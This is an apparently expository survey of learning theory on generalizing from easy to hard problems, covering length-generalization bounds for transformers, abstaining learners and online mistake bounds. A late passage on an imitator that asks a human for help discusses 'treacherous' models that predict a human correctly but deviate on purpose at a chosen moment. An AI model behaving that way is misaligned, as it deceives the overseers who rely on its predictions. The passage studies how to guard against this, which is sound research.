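A *context-free grammar* is a set of replacement rules that generates strings, such as all properly nested sequences of brackets. Only finitely many grammars have complexity at most $c$, so $N(F_c)$ is again finite. But Chen and colleagues show that no computable function of $c$ bounds it from above.

Suppose there were such a function, $g(c)$. Given any two grammars, we could let $c$ be the complexity of the more complex one and use a standard parsing algorithm to check every string of up to $g(c)$ symbols against both. If the grammars agreed on all of these strings, they would generate the same strings at every length, by the definition of length complexity. This procedure would therefore decide whether any two grammars are equivalent, which is provably impossible, so no such function exists.

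Conversely, if some procedure decides whether two descriptions define the same rule, we can use it to find every pair in $F_c$ that differs, then search for the shortest string that separates each such pair. The length of the longest of these strings is the bound. A class of rules therefore has a computable length bound exactly when equivalence is decidable.

This result separates two kinds of success that E. Mark Gold distinguished in 1967. In *identification in the limit*, the learner goes through a list of all candidate rules and keeps the first one that fits the data so far. Every wrong candidate listed before the true rule eventually gets some string wrong, so the learner eventually settles permanently on a correct rule. This works for context-free grammars too, but the learner can't tell when this has happened.

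Gold's stricter notion, *finite identification*, requires the learner to wait until it is certain of the correct rule before committing. This is impossible even if the candidates are the finite sets of strings, because a longer, unlabelled string may always belong to the set. Chen and colleagues relax the requirement by also telling the learner a limit on the complexity of the true rule. The learner can then commit once $N$ reaches the length bound, which is possible exactly when a computable length bound exists. Under Gold's looser notion, the learner ends up with the right rule but cannot be certain of it, whereas a learner with a length bound and a known $c$ can.

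### What replaces i.i.d. sampling

The Occam bound holds whatever the true rule is and assumes only an i.i.d. sample. The length theorem makes no assumption about how often instances occur in training or in use, but it relies on four other assumptions.

The most demanding condition is that the training data contain *every* short string. Consider an automaton that answers "yes" once it has read twenty ones, anywhere in the string. It answers "yes" to only one of the roughly one million strings of length 20, but to practically every random string of length 100. A learner that sees ten thousand random strings of length 20 will almost certainly see only "no" labels, and the simplest rule that fits them is to always answer "no". The Occam bound correctly certifies that this rule has low error on strings of length 20, but the rule is wrong on nearly all strings of length 100.

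The labels must also be free of errors, because a single wrong label eliminates the true rule.

We can tell whether $N$ is large enough only if we know an upper bound on the true rule's complexity. We can't get this bound from the data, because the true rule could be an "if easy, else" rule that switches only on inputs longer than $N$.

Finally, the learner must find the least complex fitting rule. For automata this is NP-hard in general, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary training of neural networks does something different. They study the ideal learner because the real training process is hard to analyse. The learner doesn't need to find the exact minimum if the rule it returns is within the limit $c$, since only the true rule fits there. The guarantee does not cover fitting rules above the limit.

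### Short sums with carries and long sums without them

We can turn addition into a yes-or-no task by asking whether a proposed answer is right. We write each problem as a string of columns from right to left, where each column contains two digits to add and one digit of the proposed answer. For 27 + 35 = 62, the string is (7, 5, 2) followed by (2, 3, 6).

An automaton can check ordinary addition with three states: "no carry", "carry" and "mistake found". It accepts only if it finishes in the "no carry" state. Columnwise addition needs only two states, "no mistake" and "mistake found".

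The bound of $2c-2$ holds for any alphabet, so with $c = 3$ it gives a length of four columns. The correct labels for all strings of up to four columns therefore determine ordinary addition for sums of any length. Decimal addition has 1,000 possible columns, so this takes 1,001,001,001,001 labelled strings. Binary addition has 8 possible columns, so it takes 4,681.

This works because short sums include carries. Columnwise addition accepts even the single column (7, 5, 2), while ordinary addition rejects it because a carry is left over. The two-state rule for columnwise addition therefore doesn't fit all short strings, and the simplest rule that does is the three-state rule for ordinary addition.

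If the training data contains no column in which the two digits to add sum to ten or more, ordinary and columnwise addition agree on every training string. The learner will then return a two-state automaton, such as columnwise addition, however long the training sums are. That automaton will extrapolate correctly to longer sums without carries, but it will also accept 27 + 35 = 52, which omits the carry.

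The theorem therefore covers problems that are harder because they are longer, but not problems with a feature missing from the training data. The carry-free data violate the assumption of full coverage, and making the examples longer does not change that.

### From automata to transformers

Chen and colleagues are mainly interested in transformers, for which the theory grew out of a conjecture about programming languages. In 2021, Gail Weiss and colleagues introduced RASP, a small language with operations that imitate a transformer's. In 2023, Hattie Zhou and colleagues proposed the *RASP-L conjecture*, that transformers tend to generalize to longer inputs on tasks that a short program can solve in RASP-L, a version of RASP that restricts how programs use positions in the string. The conjectured behavior resembles that of the minimum-complexity interpolator, with simplicity measured by programs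 in RASP-L.

RASP-L lacked a complete formal definition, which made it hard to prove that a task had no solution in it. Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024) filled this gap in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers* with an idealized learner. For each $n$, the learner considers transformers that accept inputs of up to $n$ symbols and match the true rule exactly on all inputs up to length $n/2$. From these it chooses one that nearly minimizes a penalty on properties such as the number of layers, the size of the weights and attention between distant positions. If a single idealized transformer, with unlimited input length and restricted use of positions, computes the true rule at all lengths, then for every sufficiently large $n$ the learner's choice is also correct up to length $n$. As with Gold's learner, the theorem does not specify how large $n$ must be.

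Huang and colleagues express many of these rules in *C-RASP*, a language whose programs count how often something has been true so far and compare the counts. *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) reports that C-RASP has since become the standard formalism for this kind of analysis.

Chen and colleagues supplied actual lengths for part of C-RASP. Their one-layer programs answer yes to a string of $n$ symbols if

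$$a \cdot (\text{number of ones}) - b \cdot n - d > 0,$$

where $a$, $b$ and $d$ are whole numbers of size at most $T$. With $a = 2$, $b = 1$ and $d = 0$, for example, the program asks whether more than half of the symbols are ones. Training on strings of length $O(T^2)$ is enough, so doubling the largest constant roughly quadruples the length that the bound calls for. Their two-layer programs make $K$ comparisons at every position, each asking whether the share of ones so far exceeds some fraction, and then combine how often each comparison came out true. For these, the bound is $O(T^{O(K)})$, which grows exponentially with the number of comparisons.

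In *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025) derive how long the short inputs must be for one- and two-layer versions of Huang and colleagues' idealized transformer. For any long string, they construct a shorter one on which the true rule and the learned rule each give nearly the same output as on the long string. If the two rules agree on all short strings, they must nearly agree on the long one. The required length grows with the size of the weights, the number of different symbols and the desired accuracy.

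### How one constant removes the bound

The first-layer comparisons in Chen and colleagues' two-layer programs contain no constant term, so they cannot test, for instance, whether there have been at most four more $a$'s than $b$'s so far. *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers* (Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues, 2026) proves that full C-RASP, which allows such constants, has no computable length bound, even for two-layer programs.

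Their proof turns any polynomial equation in whole numbers into a C-RASP program that accepts a string only if the string's symbol counts solve the equation. To express $x \cdot y = z$, the string in essence starts with some $x$'s and continues with blocks, each containing one $y$ and as many $z$'s as there were $x$'s. The number of $z$'s is then the product, and the program checks the block sizes by comparing running counts. The program accepts some string exactly when the equation has a solution. By the negative answer to Hilbert's tenth problem, no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary equation of this kind has a solution. So no algorithm can decide whether two such programs are equivalent, and by Chen and colleagues' theorem there is no computable bound.

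Yang and colleagues extend the result to transformers that round their numbers everywhere except inside the attention step, because these transformers compute exactly the rules that C-RASP can express. No algorithm can determine when the training strings for such a transformer are long enough, even given a limit on the size of the true rule.

If a transformer also rounds inside attention, it can only count up to some threshold, and there is again a bound on how long inputs must be to determine the rule for all longer ones. The bound is exponential in the size of the program or network, and in general it can't be improved. For example, a program that accepts a string of $a$'s only if there are exactly a billion of them needs about 30 bits to store the number, but on every shorter string it gives the same answer as a program that rejects everything.

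Training on every string up to an exponential length takes a doubly exponential number of strings. *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (Zetzsche, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) shows that a single exponential number is enough, both for the programs that count only up to a threshold and for one-layer C-RASP. Two different programs always disagree on some string with a short compressed description, such as "repeat $a$ a billion times, then write $b$", so it is enough to train on the strings with short descriptions of this form. Some of these strings are still enormously long, so the result reduces the number of training strings but not the length they must reach.

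The number of strings needed depends on how compactly C-RASP can express the task. Checking whether a string contains more than $k$ $a$'s takes a program whose size grows like $\log k$, so the number of strings needed is at most polynomial in $k$. Checking whether the number of $a$'s is even and no larger than $2k$ takes a program that lists all the permitted numbers, so the bound is exponential in $k$. Zetzsche and colleagues use this difference to explain why transformers fail to extend the second task to longer strings at moderate values of $k$, although C-RASP can express it for every $k$. The explanation is plausible but not proved, since an upper bound does not show that a learner needs that many strings.

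### Random strings instead of all strings

*Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) drops the assumption of full coverage. The learner receives $m$ random strings of length up to $K$ and returns a transformer that fits them all. The transformers round all numbers, including those inside attention, and have no positional encodings.

The proof follows the true rule and the learned rule through a string with a single automaton, which records whether they have disagreed so far. For this type of transformer, the automaton never returns to a state that it has left. It can therefore change state at most $C$ times, where $C$ depends on the sizes of the two networks, and then it settles for good. With $s$ different symbols, each equally likely, every new symbol has a chance of at least $1/s$ of moving an unsettled automaton on. The probability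 that it has settled after $K$ symbols is therefore at least

$$a_C(K) = \Pr[\text{at least } C \text{ successes in } K \text{ trials with success probability } 1/s].$$

If $e$ is the certificate for random strings of length up to $K$, the error at any greater maximum length is at most

$$\frac{s}{s-1}\cdot\frac{e}{a_C(K)}.$$

For a learner that returns an arbitrary network that fits the data, $e$ is essentially the Occam bound, where the description length is the total number of bits in the network's weights. So an Occam bound can be part of a guarantee for longer inputs, but only after it is divided by $a_C(K)$, a number that depends on the structure of the rules. This number replaces the weight ratio from the overlap theorems.

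With two symbols and $C = 20$, as for the automaton that waits for twenty ones, $a_C(K)$ is zero below length 20, so no number of training strings gives a guarantee. At length 20 it is about one in a million, so the learner needs about a million times as many strings as a certificate for length 20 alone would require. At length 40 it is 56%, which reduces the number of strings required by a factor of about 590,000 compared with length 20. Using even longer strings can reduce the remaining number by less than half. Henry and colleagues also construct cases in which the actual error depends on $m$ and $a_C(K)$ in this way, up to a constant factor.

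Such a threshold would fit a 2021 experiment cited by Yang and colleagues, in which models trained on 15-digit sums could not add 20-digit numbers, but models trained on 30-digit sums generalized to 60 digits. However, Henry and colleagues' bounds give growth rates rather than usable numbers, because they contain very large constants that depend on the network's precision. The bounds also assume an idealized learner.

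The basic theorem does not cover the three-state addition checker, which can switch between "carry" and "no carry" many times in one sum. An extension adds attention heads that attend only to the last few positions. These heads are enough to check addition, because a column and its proposed answer determine which carry the column must have received, and the network only has to compare that with the previous column. With 1,000 different columns, however, the guaranteed chance of progress at each step falls to one in a million or less, so the bound is useful only when training sums have more than a million columns. Those sums must also contain every kind of column, including those that produce a carry.

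## What a few labels, abstention or feedback on hard problems can buy

One labelled problem with a carry is enough to refute columnwise addition, which gives the right answer on all 503 million carry-free problems. A little information from the hard problems can therefore be more useful than any amount of easy data. This information can be labels collected in advance, unlabelled problems, or corrections given after the learner has answered.

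### Six hundred labelled hard problems

Suppose someone has finished training a rule and then draws $m'$ problems with correct answers at random from the hard distribution. By Hoeffding's inequality, the measured accuracy exceeds the true accuracy on hard problems by more than $t$ with probability at most $\exp(-2m't^2)$. For a margin of 5 points and 95% confidence, this requires

$$m' = \frac{\ln 20}{2 \times 0.05^2} \approx 600.$$

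Bounding the rule's error from both above and below takes 738 problems. If the rule answers every problem correctly, 59 are enough to put its error below 5%, since a rule with a higher error would pass with a probability of less than $0.95^{59}$, or about 4.85%. As in any test on fresh problems, the length of the rule's description does not matter.

The number of labelled hard problems needed depends on whether the rule is fixed first. Someone who tests 100 trained models and keeps the best one needs about 1,520 problems, because the union bound has to cover all 100. Someone who uses the labelled problems to choose among all rules of up to 90 bits needs about 13,100, by the Hoeffding version of the Occam bound, and is then using the hard distribution as the training distribution.

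Zhu and colleagues prove a version for language models, whose answers vary from one attempt to the next. If a model answers each of $m'$ questions from the new distribution $n'$ times, then with probability at least $1-d$,

$$\text{accuracy} \ge \text{measured accuracy} - \left(1 + \frac{1}{\sqrt{n'}}\right)\sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/d)}{2m'}}.$$

With 4,096 questions, 64 answers to each and a failure probability of 5%, the penalty is 2.4 points, the same as for a test on fresh questions from the training distribution.

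They applied this to the students from their four domains, testing each one on the other three. All twelve lower limits on accuracy were above zero, and nine were above the original model's accuracy. The student trained on mathematics improved in every other domain, and on general knowledge its lower limit was 25.9 points above the original model. Training in the other domains did little or nothing for mathematics. The worst result there was for the student trained on database queries, whose lower limit was 4 points below the original model, though the penalty accounts for 2.4 of those points. The limits for database queries were above zero but still poor. All were below 13%, so no student trained in another domain can have scored much above 15%. These tests changed the subject more than the difficulty, but the theorem applies equally to both kinds of change.

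The theorem requires a checker that can grade answers to the new problems. Zhu and colleagues mention symbolic checkers for mathematics, unit tests for programs, and execution for database queries. If experts supply the labels instead, the test measures agreement with the experts. If a share $b$ of their labels is wrong, the rule's accuracy can differ from this agreement by up to $b$, however many problems they label. With 10% wrong labels, the margin from the 600 problems is 15 points instead of 5.

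### Answering only where no rival rule objects

A learner that has no labels for hard problems and must answer all of them cannot escape the limit for two possible true rules. A learner that may abstain can. In the model of Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, the learner receives labelled easy instances and unlabelled hard ones, and returns a rule $h$ that may decline to answer. With probability at least $1-d$, the rule must satisfy both

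$$\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{hard}}}[h \text{ answers } x \text{ wrongly}] \le e \qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{easy}}}[h \text{ abstains on } x] \le e.$$

The second condition rules out a learner that always abstains. It limits abstention only on the easy distribution, because in general no learner can be guaranteed to answer hard problems.

Their algorithm, Rejectron, first trains a rule $h$ on the easy problems in the usual way. It then searches for another candidate rule that agrees with $h$ on every training instance but disagrees with it on more than a fraction $e$ of the unlabelled hard ones. If it finds one, it abstains from then on wherever the two rules disagree, and searches again among the remaining instances. Each round removes more than a fraction $e$ of the hard sample, so there are at most $1/e$ rounds.

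The proof that few wrong answers remain is short. The true rule $f$ is itself a candidate, and it agrees with $h$ on the training data. If $h$ were wrong on more than a share $e$ of the remaining hard instances, $f$ would be a rival, and the algorithm would not have stopped. An argument like the one behind the Occam bound then limits abstention on easy instances. The algorithm never abstains on a training instance, and only a limited number of regions can result from so few rounds, so a region that contains the whole sample probably contains nearly all of the easy distribution. For a class of VC dimension $v$ and $n$ instances of each kind, the limit on abstention is

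$$e^* = \sqrt{\frac{8v\ln(2n)}{n}} + \frac{8\ln(16/d)}{n},$$

and the limit on wrong answers is $2e^*$. With a VC dimension of 10 and $d = 1\%$, a million instances of each kind give 3.4% and 6.8%. Ten thousand give 29% and 57%, which is hardly useful. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that for some classes no learner can avoid the square root, so halving the limits takes roughly four times as much data.

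If the candidates are ordinary and columnwise addition, they give different answers to every hard problem, so the algorithm answers all the easy problems and none of the hard ones. Its guarantee holds, but people learn only that the training data did not determine how to carry. If the candidates are instead ordinary addition and the rule that misreads a 9 in the last column, the misreading rule no longer fits the data after a few hundred easy problems. Ordinary addition is then the only candidate left, and the algorithm answers every hard problem correctly. The divergence-based bound still allowed an error of 16.2% for this pair.

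The abstention rate on hard problems exceeds the rate on easy ones by at most the *total variation distance* between the two distributions, which is the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of instances. If the distributions share no instances, this distance is 1 and the limit is vacuous. If they overlap, the density ratio of the hard distribution to the easy one gives a better limit. For example, if 1% of the training problems have carries and the ratio is 100, a learner that abstains on 0.05% of the training distribution abstains on at most 5% of the hard problems.

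Kalai and Kanade (2021) stress in *Efficient Learning with Arbitrary Covariate Shift* that such guarantees require both the unlabelled instances and the right to abstain. A trained rule may err only on one kind of instance that is very rare in training, and the hard distribution may consist entirely of that kind. The learner can detect this only by looking at the hard instances. In a small experiment, Goldwasser and colleagues trained a classifier on handwritten lower-case letters and tested it on a mixture of lower-case and capital letters. A simple variant of their method abstained mostly on the capitals and was highly accurate on the letters it classified.

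The guarantee also assumes that the true rule is among the candidates. If the best candidate errs on a share $\eta$ of each distribution, Goldwasser and colleagues show that errors and abstentions together cannot in general fall below the order of $\sqrt{\eta}$. For $\eta = 1\%$, that is on the order of 10%.

### One verdict for the whole batch

Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, let the learner accept or reject the hard distribution as a whole. If it accepts, its rule must, with high probability, have an error of at most $e$ on that distribution. The learner must accept, again with high probability, if the hard instances have the same distribution as the easy ones, but it may reject any other distribution.

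This allows a learner to reject every set of harder problems it is given. Klivans and colleagues do better for certain classes of rules by checking only the statistics that matter to those rules. One of their tests compares the averages of products of a few input coordinates on the easy and hard distributions. Suppose the candidate rules are close to low-degree polynomials. The squared difference between two such polynomials is also a polynomial, so if those averages match, two candidates that nearly agree on the easy distribution also nearly agree on the hard one. In the addition task, even the simplest average differs. Digits average 3.0 in carry-free problems and about 4.6 in hard ones, so the test would reject the hard problems even if the learner had found ordinary addition.

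The method also requires a known and convenient easy distribution, such as a Gaussian or uniformly random bits, and even then it can be slow. Klivans and colleagues prove that any learner with a test of this kind needs time exponential in the number of coordinates to learn convex sets, while ordinary learning takes time exponential in roughly the square root of that number.

When no candidate fits perfectly, the usual guarantee allows an error of $\lambda + \mathrm{opt} + e$, where $\mathrm{opt}$ is the lowest training error of any candidate and $\lambda$ is the joint error from the divergence bounds. If the two distributions are in fact identical, $\lambda$ is twice $\mathrm{opt}$, so a class whose best rule errs 5% of the time has a limit of 15%. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, removes the separate $\mathrm{opt}$ term by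 asking for a rule with a low value of

$$\max_{g}\Big(\Pr_{x \sim D_{\text{hard}}}[h(x) \ne g(x)] - \mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(g)\Big),$$

where $g$ ranges over the candidates. The hard error of $h$ is at most this value plus $\lambda$, and estimating the value takes no hard labels. With ordinary and columnwise addition as candidates, no rule brings it below 50%, because both candidates have zero easy error and every answer to a hard problem contradicts at least one of them. If someone leaves columnwise addition out of the class, the value for ordinary addition drops to zero. But if columnwise addition is the true rule, $\lambda$ is then 100%, and nobody can detect that without labels.

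### Training a critic to disagree

Practitioners often want an estimate of the error on new data, and will accept an assumption that they cannot prove. In 2023, Rosenfeld and Garg proposed training a second network, the *critic*, to agree with the first on the easy data and disagree with it as much as possible on the unlabelled hard data. Let $\Delta(h, g)$ be how often rules $h$ and $g$ disagree on hard instances minus how often they disagree on easy ones. If the same true rule $f$ applies to both distributions, then

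$$\mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{hard}}}(h) = \mathrm{err}_{D_{\text{easy}}}(h) + \Delta(h, f).$$

Computing $\Delta(h, f)$ requires labels for hard problems, so the method substitutes the critic for $f$. The result is an upper limit on the error on hard problems if the critic's discrepancy is at least as large as the true rule's. The argument for this assumption is that the critic is trained to make its discrepancy with the trained rule large, while the true rule was not chosen for that purpose. With 10,000 easy and 10,000 hard instances and a failure probability of 1%, the allowance for chance is only 3.4 percentage points.

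This improves on measuring disagreement among the rules a learner already has, which is zero if the learner has only columnwise addition. A critic that discovers carrying would disagree with columnwise addition on every hard problem and raise the limit to 100%. If the trained rule were ordinary addition, a critic that discovered columnwise addition would also raise the limit to 100%. It is more dangerous for the estimate to be too low, which happens if training the critic never produces a rule that carries, because the assumption is then false.

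Mishra and Liu (2025), in *ODD*, report that the original limits almost always held on real data but were often too pessimistic. Where the two distributions overlap, the critic's training rewards both agreement and disagreement, so Mishra and Liu drop the reward for disagreement there. This further assumes that, in the overlap, the trained rule errs no more often in use than in training. Their limits were tighter on several benchmarks and remained reliable. The refinement does not tighten the limits for sums with carries, because the supports are disjoint and there is no overlap.

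### At most 90 mistakes, in any order

Suppose the learner has to answer every problem but sees the correct answer afterwards. It starts by giving each rule $h$ the weight $2^{-L(h)}$. By Kraft's inequality, these weights sum to at most 1. For each problem, the learner adds up the weights of the remaining rules that give each answer, and chooses the answer with the largest total. After seeing the correct answer, it discards every rule that was wrong.

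When the learner errs, the correct answer had no more weight behind it than the answer the learner gave, so it had at most half of the total. Only that half survives. After $M$ mistakes, the surviving weight is at most $2^{-M}$. The true rule always survives, and it has weight $2^{-L}$, so

$$2^{-L} \le 2^{-M}, \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad M \le L.$$

If ordinary addition takes 90 bits to describe, the vote makes at most 90 mistakes on any sequence of addition problems. This bound holds with certainty and requires no assumption about the distribution of problems.

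The limit of 90 mistakes requires that the learner be told the correct answer each time. If there are ten possible answers and the learner is told only "right" or "wrong", a mistake may remove as little as a tenth of the weight, and the limit rises to 592. The limit also depends on the vote. In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) contrast predictors that average over all rules with predictors that use the single most probable rule. Error limits for the first kind typically grow with the logarithm of one over the prior probability of the truth, while limits for the second grow with one over that probability itself. A learner that always uses the shortest surviving rule may discard only one rule per mistake, so for a 90-bit truth its limit is about $2^{90}$, or $10^{27}$.

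The limit of $L$ mistakes does not restrict when they happen. Suppose there are $2^L$ equally weighted rules that agree on all easy problems and give every possible combination of yes-or-no answers to a list of $L$ hard ones. Easy problems then eliminate none of the rules. On each hard problem, half of the rules still consistent with the earlier answers contradict the learner's answer, and the true rule may be among them. So even after a million correct answers on easy problems, any learner may get the first $L$ hard problems wrong.

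Addition is an easier case. If columnwise and ordinary addition are the only rules that fit the easy problems, the vote gets the first carry problem wrong, discards columnwise addition and makes no more mistakes. In general, the number of future mistakes is at most the base-2 logarithm of the ratio of the remaining rules' total weight to the true rule's weight. Practice on easy problems lowers this bound only if it eliminates rules.

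Solomonoff's convergence theorem is the counterpart for random sequences and predictions in the form of probabilities. Suppose a mixture gives weight $2^{-L}$ to the process that generates a sequence of bits. The mixture then assigns every sequence at least $2^{-L}$ times its true probability, which limits its total extra logarithmic loss to $L$ bits. Let $p_t$ be the true probability that bit $t$ is 1, given the earlier bits, and $M_t$ the mixture's. A standard inequality between logarithmic and squared loss gives

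$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \mathbb{E}\big[(M_t - p_t)^2\big] \le \frac{L\ln 2}{2}.$$

For 90 bits, the right side is about 31. An infinite sum can stay below 31 only if its terms eventually become tiny, so the predictions converge to the true probabilities without any i.i.d. assumption. But as with the vote, the bound gives no time limit for this. The squared gap can stay near zero for a million additions without a carry and then jump close to 1 at the first carry.

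### When one mistake is decisive

Ninety mistakes do little harm in a system that corrects spelling, but *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* objects that a limit on the number of mistakes does not rule out a mistake on a pivotal decision. If the learner has seen nothing like that decision before, we have no reason to expect the right answer. According to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024), nearly all of learning theory assumes that "no single mistake is too costly". Most online algorithms in effect try every kind of behaviour and keep what works, which is acceptable only if nothing they try does irreparable harm. The paper therefore argues that high-stakes systems should be able to ask a designated supervisor for help.

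Before its answers matter, a learner could use *active learning*, requesting the correct answers to problems on which the surviving rules split evenly. Each answer removes half of the rules, so about 20 questions can narrow a million candidates to one. But *Statistical learning theory and robust concept learning* points out that an even split may not exist. Suppose the candidates are ordinary addition and a billion variants, each differing from it on a single problem that no other variant gets wrong. If ordinary addition is true, each question eliminates at most one variant. Classes made up of all computer programs contain many families like this, and a variant that fails only on the pivotal decision would belong to one.

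### Asking a human when probable rules disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda propose a learner, the *imitator*, that tries to act as a human demonstrator would in a world that never resets after an error. It ranks possible models of the human by posterior probability, and uses a model only if its probability is at least $\alpha$ times the total probability of that model and all those ranked above it. For each possible action, the imitator finds the lowest probability that any of the models in use gives to the human taking it, and takes the action with that probability. If the models disagree, these minimum probabilities add up to less than 1. With the remaining probability, the imitator lets the human choose the action and learns from what the human does.

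After many carry-free sums, the odds favour columnwise addition, the wrong rule, over ordinary addition by $2^{30}$ to 1. With $\alpha$ at 1%, ordinary addition would not be in the group, and the imitator would answer 52 to 27 + 35 without querying the human. It queries the human only if $\alpha$ is below about one in a billion. Cohen and colleagues prove that the true model stays in the group forever with probability at least $1 - \alpha/w$, where $w$ is its prior probability. So $\alpha$ has to be well below $w$, and nobody knows $w$. They name this as one of the two main weaknesses of their results, along with the assumption that the true model of the human is on the list.

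They also prove that requests for help become rare. If $\theta_t$ is the probability of asking at step $t$ and there are $A$ possible actions, then

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \theta_t^3\Big] \le \frac{A}{\alpha^{3}}\left(\frac{24}{w} + 12\right).$$

Another theorem assumes that an action has the same effect whether the human or the imitator chose it. Under that assumption, events that would be extremely unlikely if the human chose every action remain unlikely with the imitator.

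In a toy example, the imitator recommends restaurants to three clients of a travel agency, who leave if the recommendations stop matching their tastes. There are 531,441 models of the human agent, and $\alpha$ is $10^{-14}$. At one point, the models in the group gave one recommendation probabilities from 11% to 44%, so the imitator made it unaided with a probability of 11%. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the imitator asked for help an average of 487 times per run, or about 4% of the times a client wanted a recommendation, and no client left.

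The theorems guarantee much less than these results suggest. With equal prior weights, the limit on the sum of cubes in this example is about $2 \times 10^{50}$, although the sum can't exceed 32,768 in a run of that length. By the same arithmetic, the theorem about unlikely events gives a limit below 100% only for events whose probability under the human is less than about $\exp(-6 \times 10^{19})$. The proofs show that such an imitator is possible in principle, and the evidence that it is practical comes from a toy example in which the list of models included the true one by construction.

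Even a perfect result would make the imitator only as good as the human. Asking the human resolves the difficulty when the problem is 27 + 35, because a schoolteacher will answer 62. On a problem that experts often get wrong, asking produces the same unreliable labels that led people to train on easy problems.

The discussion of Cohen's post *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* concentrates on how many questions the imitator has to ask. Paul Christiano describes a case with $N$ equally probable models of the human, one of them correct, and $N$ decisions. On one decision, not known in advance, all the wrong models recommend the same catastrophic action. On each of the others, a single wrong model objects to the correct action. The imitator can't distinguish these decisions, so it has to ask all $N$ times. The number of questions grows like one over the prior probability of the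 correct model. Christiano thinks this probability is probably below $2^{-10^{14}}$ for a human.

Cohen accepts the calculation but finds the case far-fetched. At the start, most wrong models will mispredict almost anything the human does, so each observation should rule out a large share of them. The remaining models could predict the human correctly but deviate on purpose at some chosen moment, much like the "if easy, else" rules. The number of questions then depends on the prior weight of these treacherous models relative to the correct one.

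Vanessa Kosoy's sketch of an algorithm makes this precise for a human who always acts the same way in the same situation and has two options. Suppose the correct model has a prior weight of at least $\delta$, and the treacherous models together have at most $\epsilon$. The imitator discards every model with a weight below $\delta$. It acts without asking only if the remaining models are unanimous or one option leads by more than $\epsilon$, since the treacherous models cannot produce such a lead by themselves. While the total surviving weight is much larger than $\epsilon$, each question removes about half of it. After that, each question removes at least one model with a weight of at least $\delta$. The total number of questions is therefore of the order of

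$$\log\frac{1}{\epsilon} + \frac{\epsilon}{\delta}.$$

If the correct model takes 90 bits and the treacherous ones together weigh as much as one 60-bit rule, the second term is about a billion. That many questions may be necessary if the weight is spread over a billion 90-bit models that each deviate on a different occasion, but one may be enough if a single model has all the weight. Christiano agrees that this answers how many questions are needed when the humans are deterministic, but he thinks there is a significant probability that the ratio is $2^{100}$ or more. He also doubts that stopping to ask is always safe, because many systems might stop at the same moment.

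Keeping many models is also difficult, because ordinary training produces one network rather than a ranked list. One could instead train several networks from different random seeds, since they sometimes disagree on unfamiliar problems, as they did in the experiments on brackets and long sums. But they can also all fail, as the one-layer networks did on long sums. If they all gave the same wrong answer, an imitator that relied on their disagreement would not ask for help.

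## What experiments on easy-to-hard training have found

Whether a good score on hard problems after training on easy ones counts as extrapolation depends on what the easy and hard problems have in common and, for a language model, on what it learned in pretraining.

### Nearly as good as hard data

The best-known positive result dates from 2024. Hase and colleagues gave the language model Llama-2-70b either easy or hard examples and then tested it on hard questions only. The questions came from four collections: school science, high-school and college science, trivia that requires combining several facts, and arithmetic word problems. They measured success by the *supervision gap recovered*,

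$$\frac{\text{Easy} - \text{Unsupervised}}{\text{Hard} - \text{Unsupervised}},$$

where each term is the accuracy on hard questions after training on easy examples, on hard examples, or on none. It was usually between 70% and 100%.

In the main experiments, the model saw only eight or ten solved examples in its prompt. In others, the researchers used 160 examples to fit a small classifier or a low-rank update. Ten high-school questions are too few to teach college physics, and Hase and colleagues suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has from pretraining. The pretraining data probably included plenty of college-level material. It may also have included the test questions, which the researchers could not check.

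A larger difference in difficulty weakened the effect. On college questions, the model recovered 74% of the gap with examples from eighth-grade science and 57% with examples from third grade. But easy data had a practical advantage when labels were unreliable. A classifier trained on easy questions with 10% wrong labels did better on hard questions than one trained on hard questions with 20% wrong labels.

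Sun and colleagues found something similar in competition mathematics, using the difficulty levels that came with the problems. Their model, Llemma-7b, already had extra pretraining on mathematics. After training on worked solutions for levels 1 to 3, it solved 14.9% of the test questions from levels 4 and 5, compared with 13.7% after training on all five levels. The difference is three of the 262 questions, so training on the easier levels worked about as well as training on all of them, though accuracy was low in both cases.

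They then trained a *reward model*, a second network that scores the steps of a solution, on the easy levels and used it to grade attempts at all levels. Reinforcement learning with these scores raised accuracy on hard questions from 14.9% to 16.0%. With another set of worked solutions, it rose from 12.2% to 14.9%, while accuracy on easy questions rose from 28% to 45%. But a different learning algorithm that also used the reward model on hard questions lowered accuracy on them to 10.7%. In programming, a reward model trained only on introductory problems selected the best of 16 attempts by a larger model, which raised the larger model's success on interview-level problems from 3.3% to 10.7%. A reward model trained on easy problems can therefore help somewhat on harder ones, though the gains were small.

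### Ten levels of difficulty, graded by models

Most of these difficulty ratings came from people. Kordi and colleagues derived theirs from language models' results on six benchmarks, using *item response theory*, a method from educational testing. It gives each question a difficulty $\beta$ and each model an ability $\theta$, and assumes that

$$\Pr[\text{correct}] = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta - \beta)}}.$$

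A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability, and a 12% chance if the difficulty is two units higher. The researchers sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal bins, trained seven models with 1 to 14 billion weights on one bin at a time, and tested them on the other nine.

Training helped most on neighbouring bins and less on distant ones, and sometimes the trained model did worse than the untrained one. On MMLU-Pro, a broad collection of exam questions, a model trained on the easiest bin did well on the bins next to it, but its performance fell quickly in the harder half. On school science, training on any bin changed almost nothing. On school word problems, Qwen models improved moderately across levels while Llama models hardly improved at all. The questions and bins were the same for both, so the improvement evidently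 depended partly on the model that training started from.

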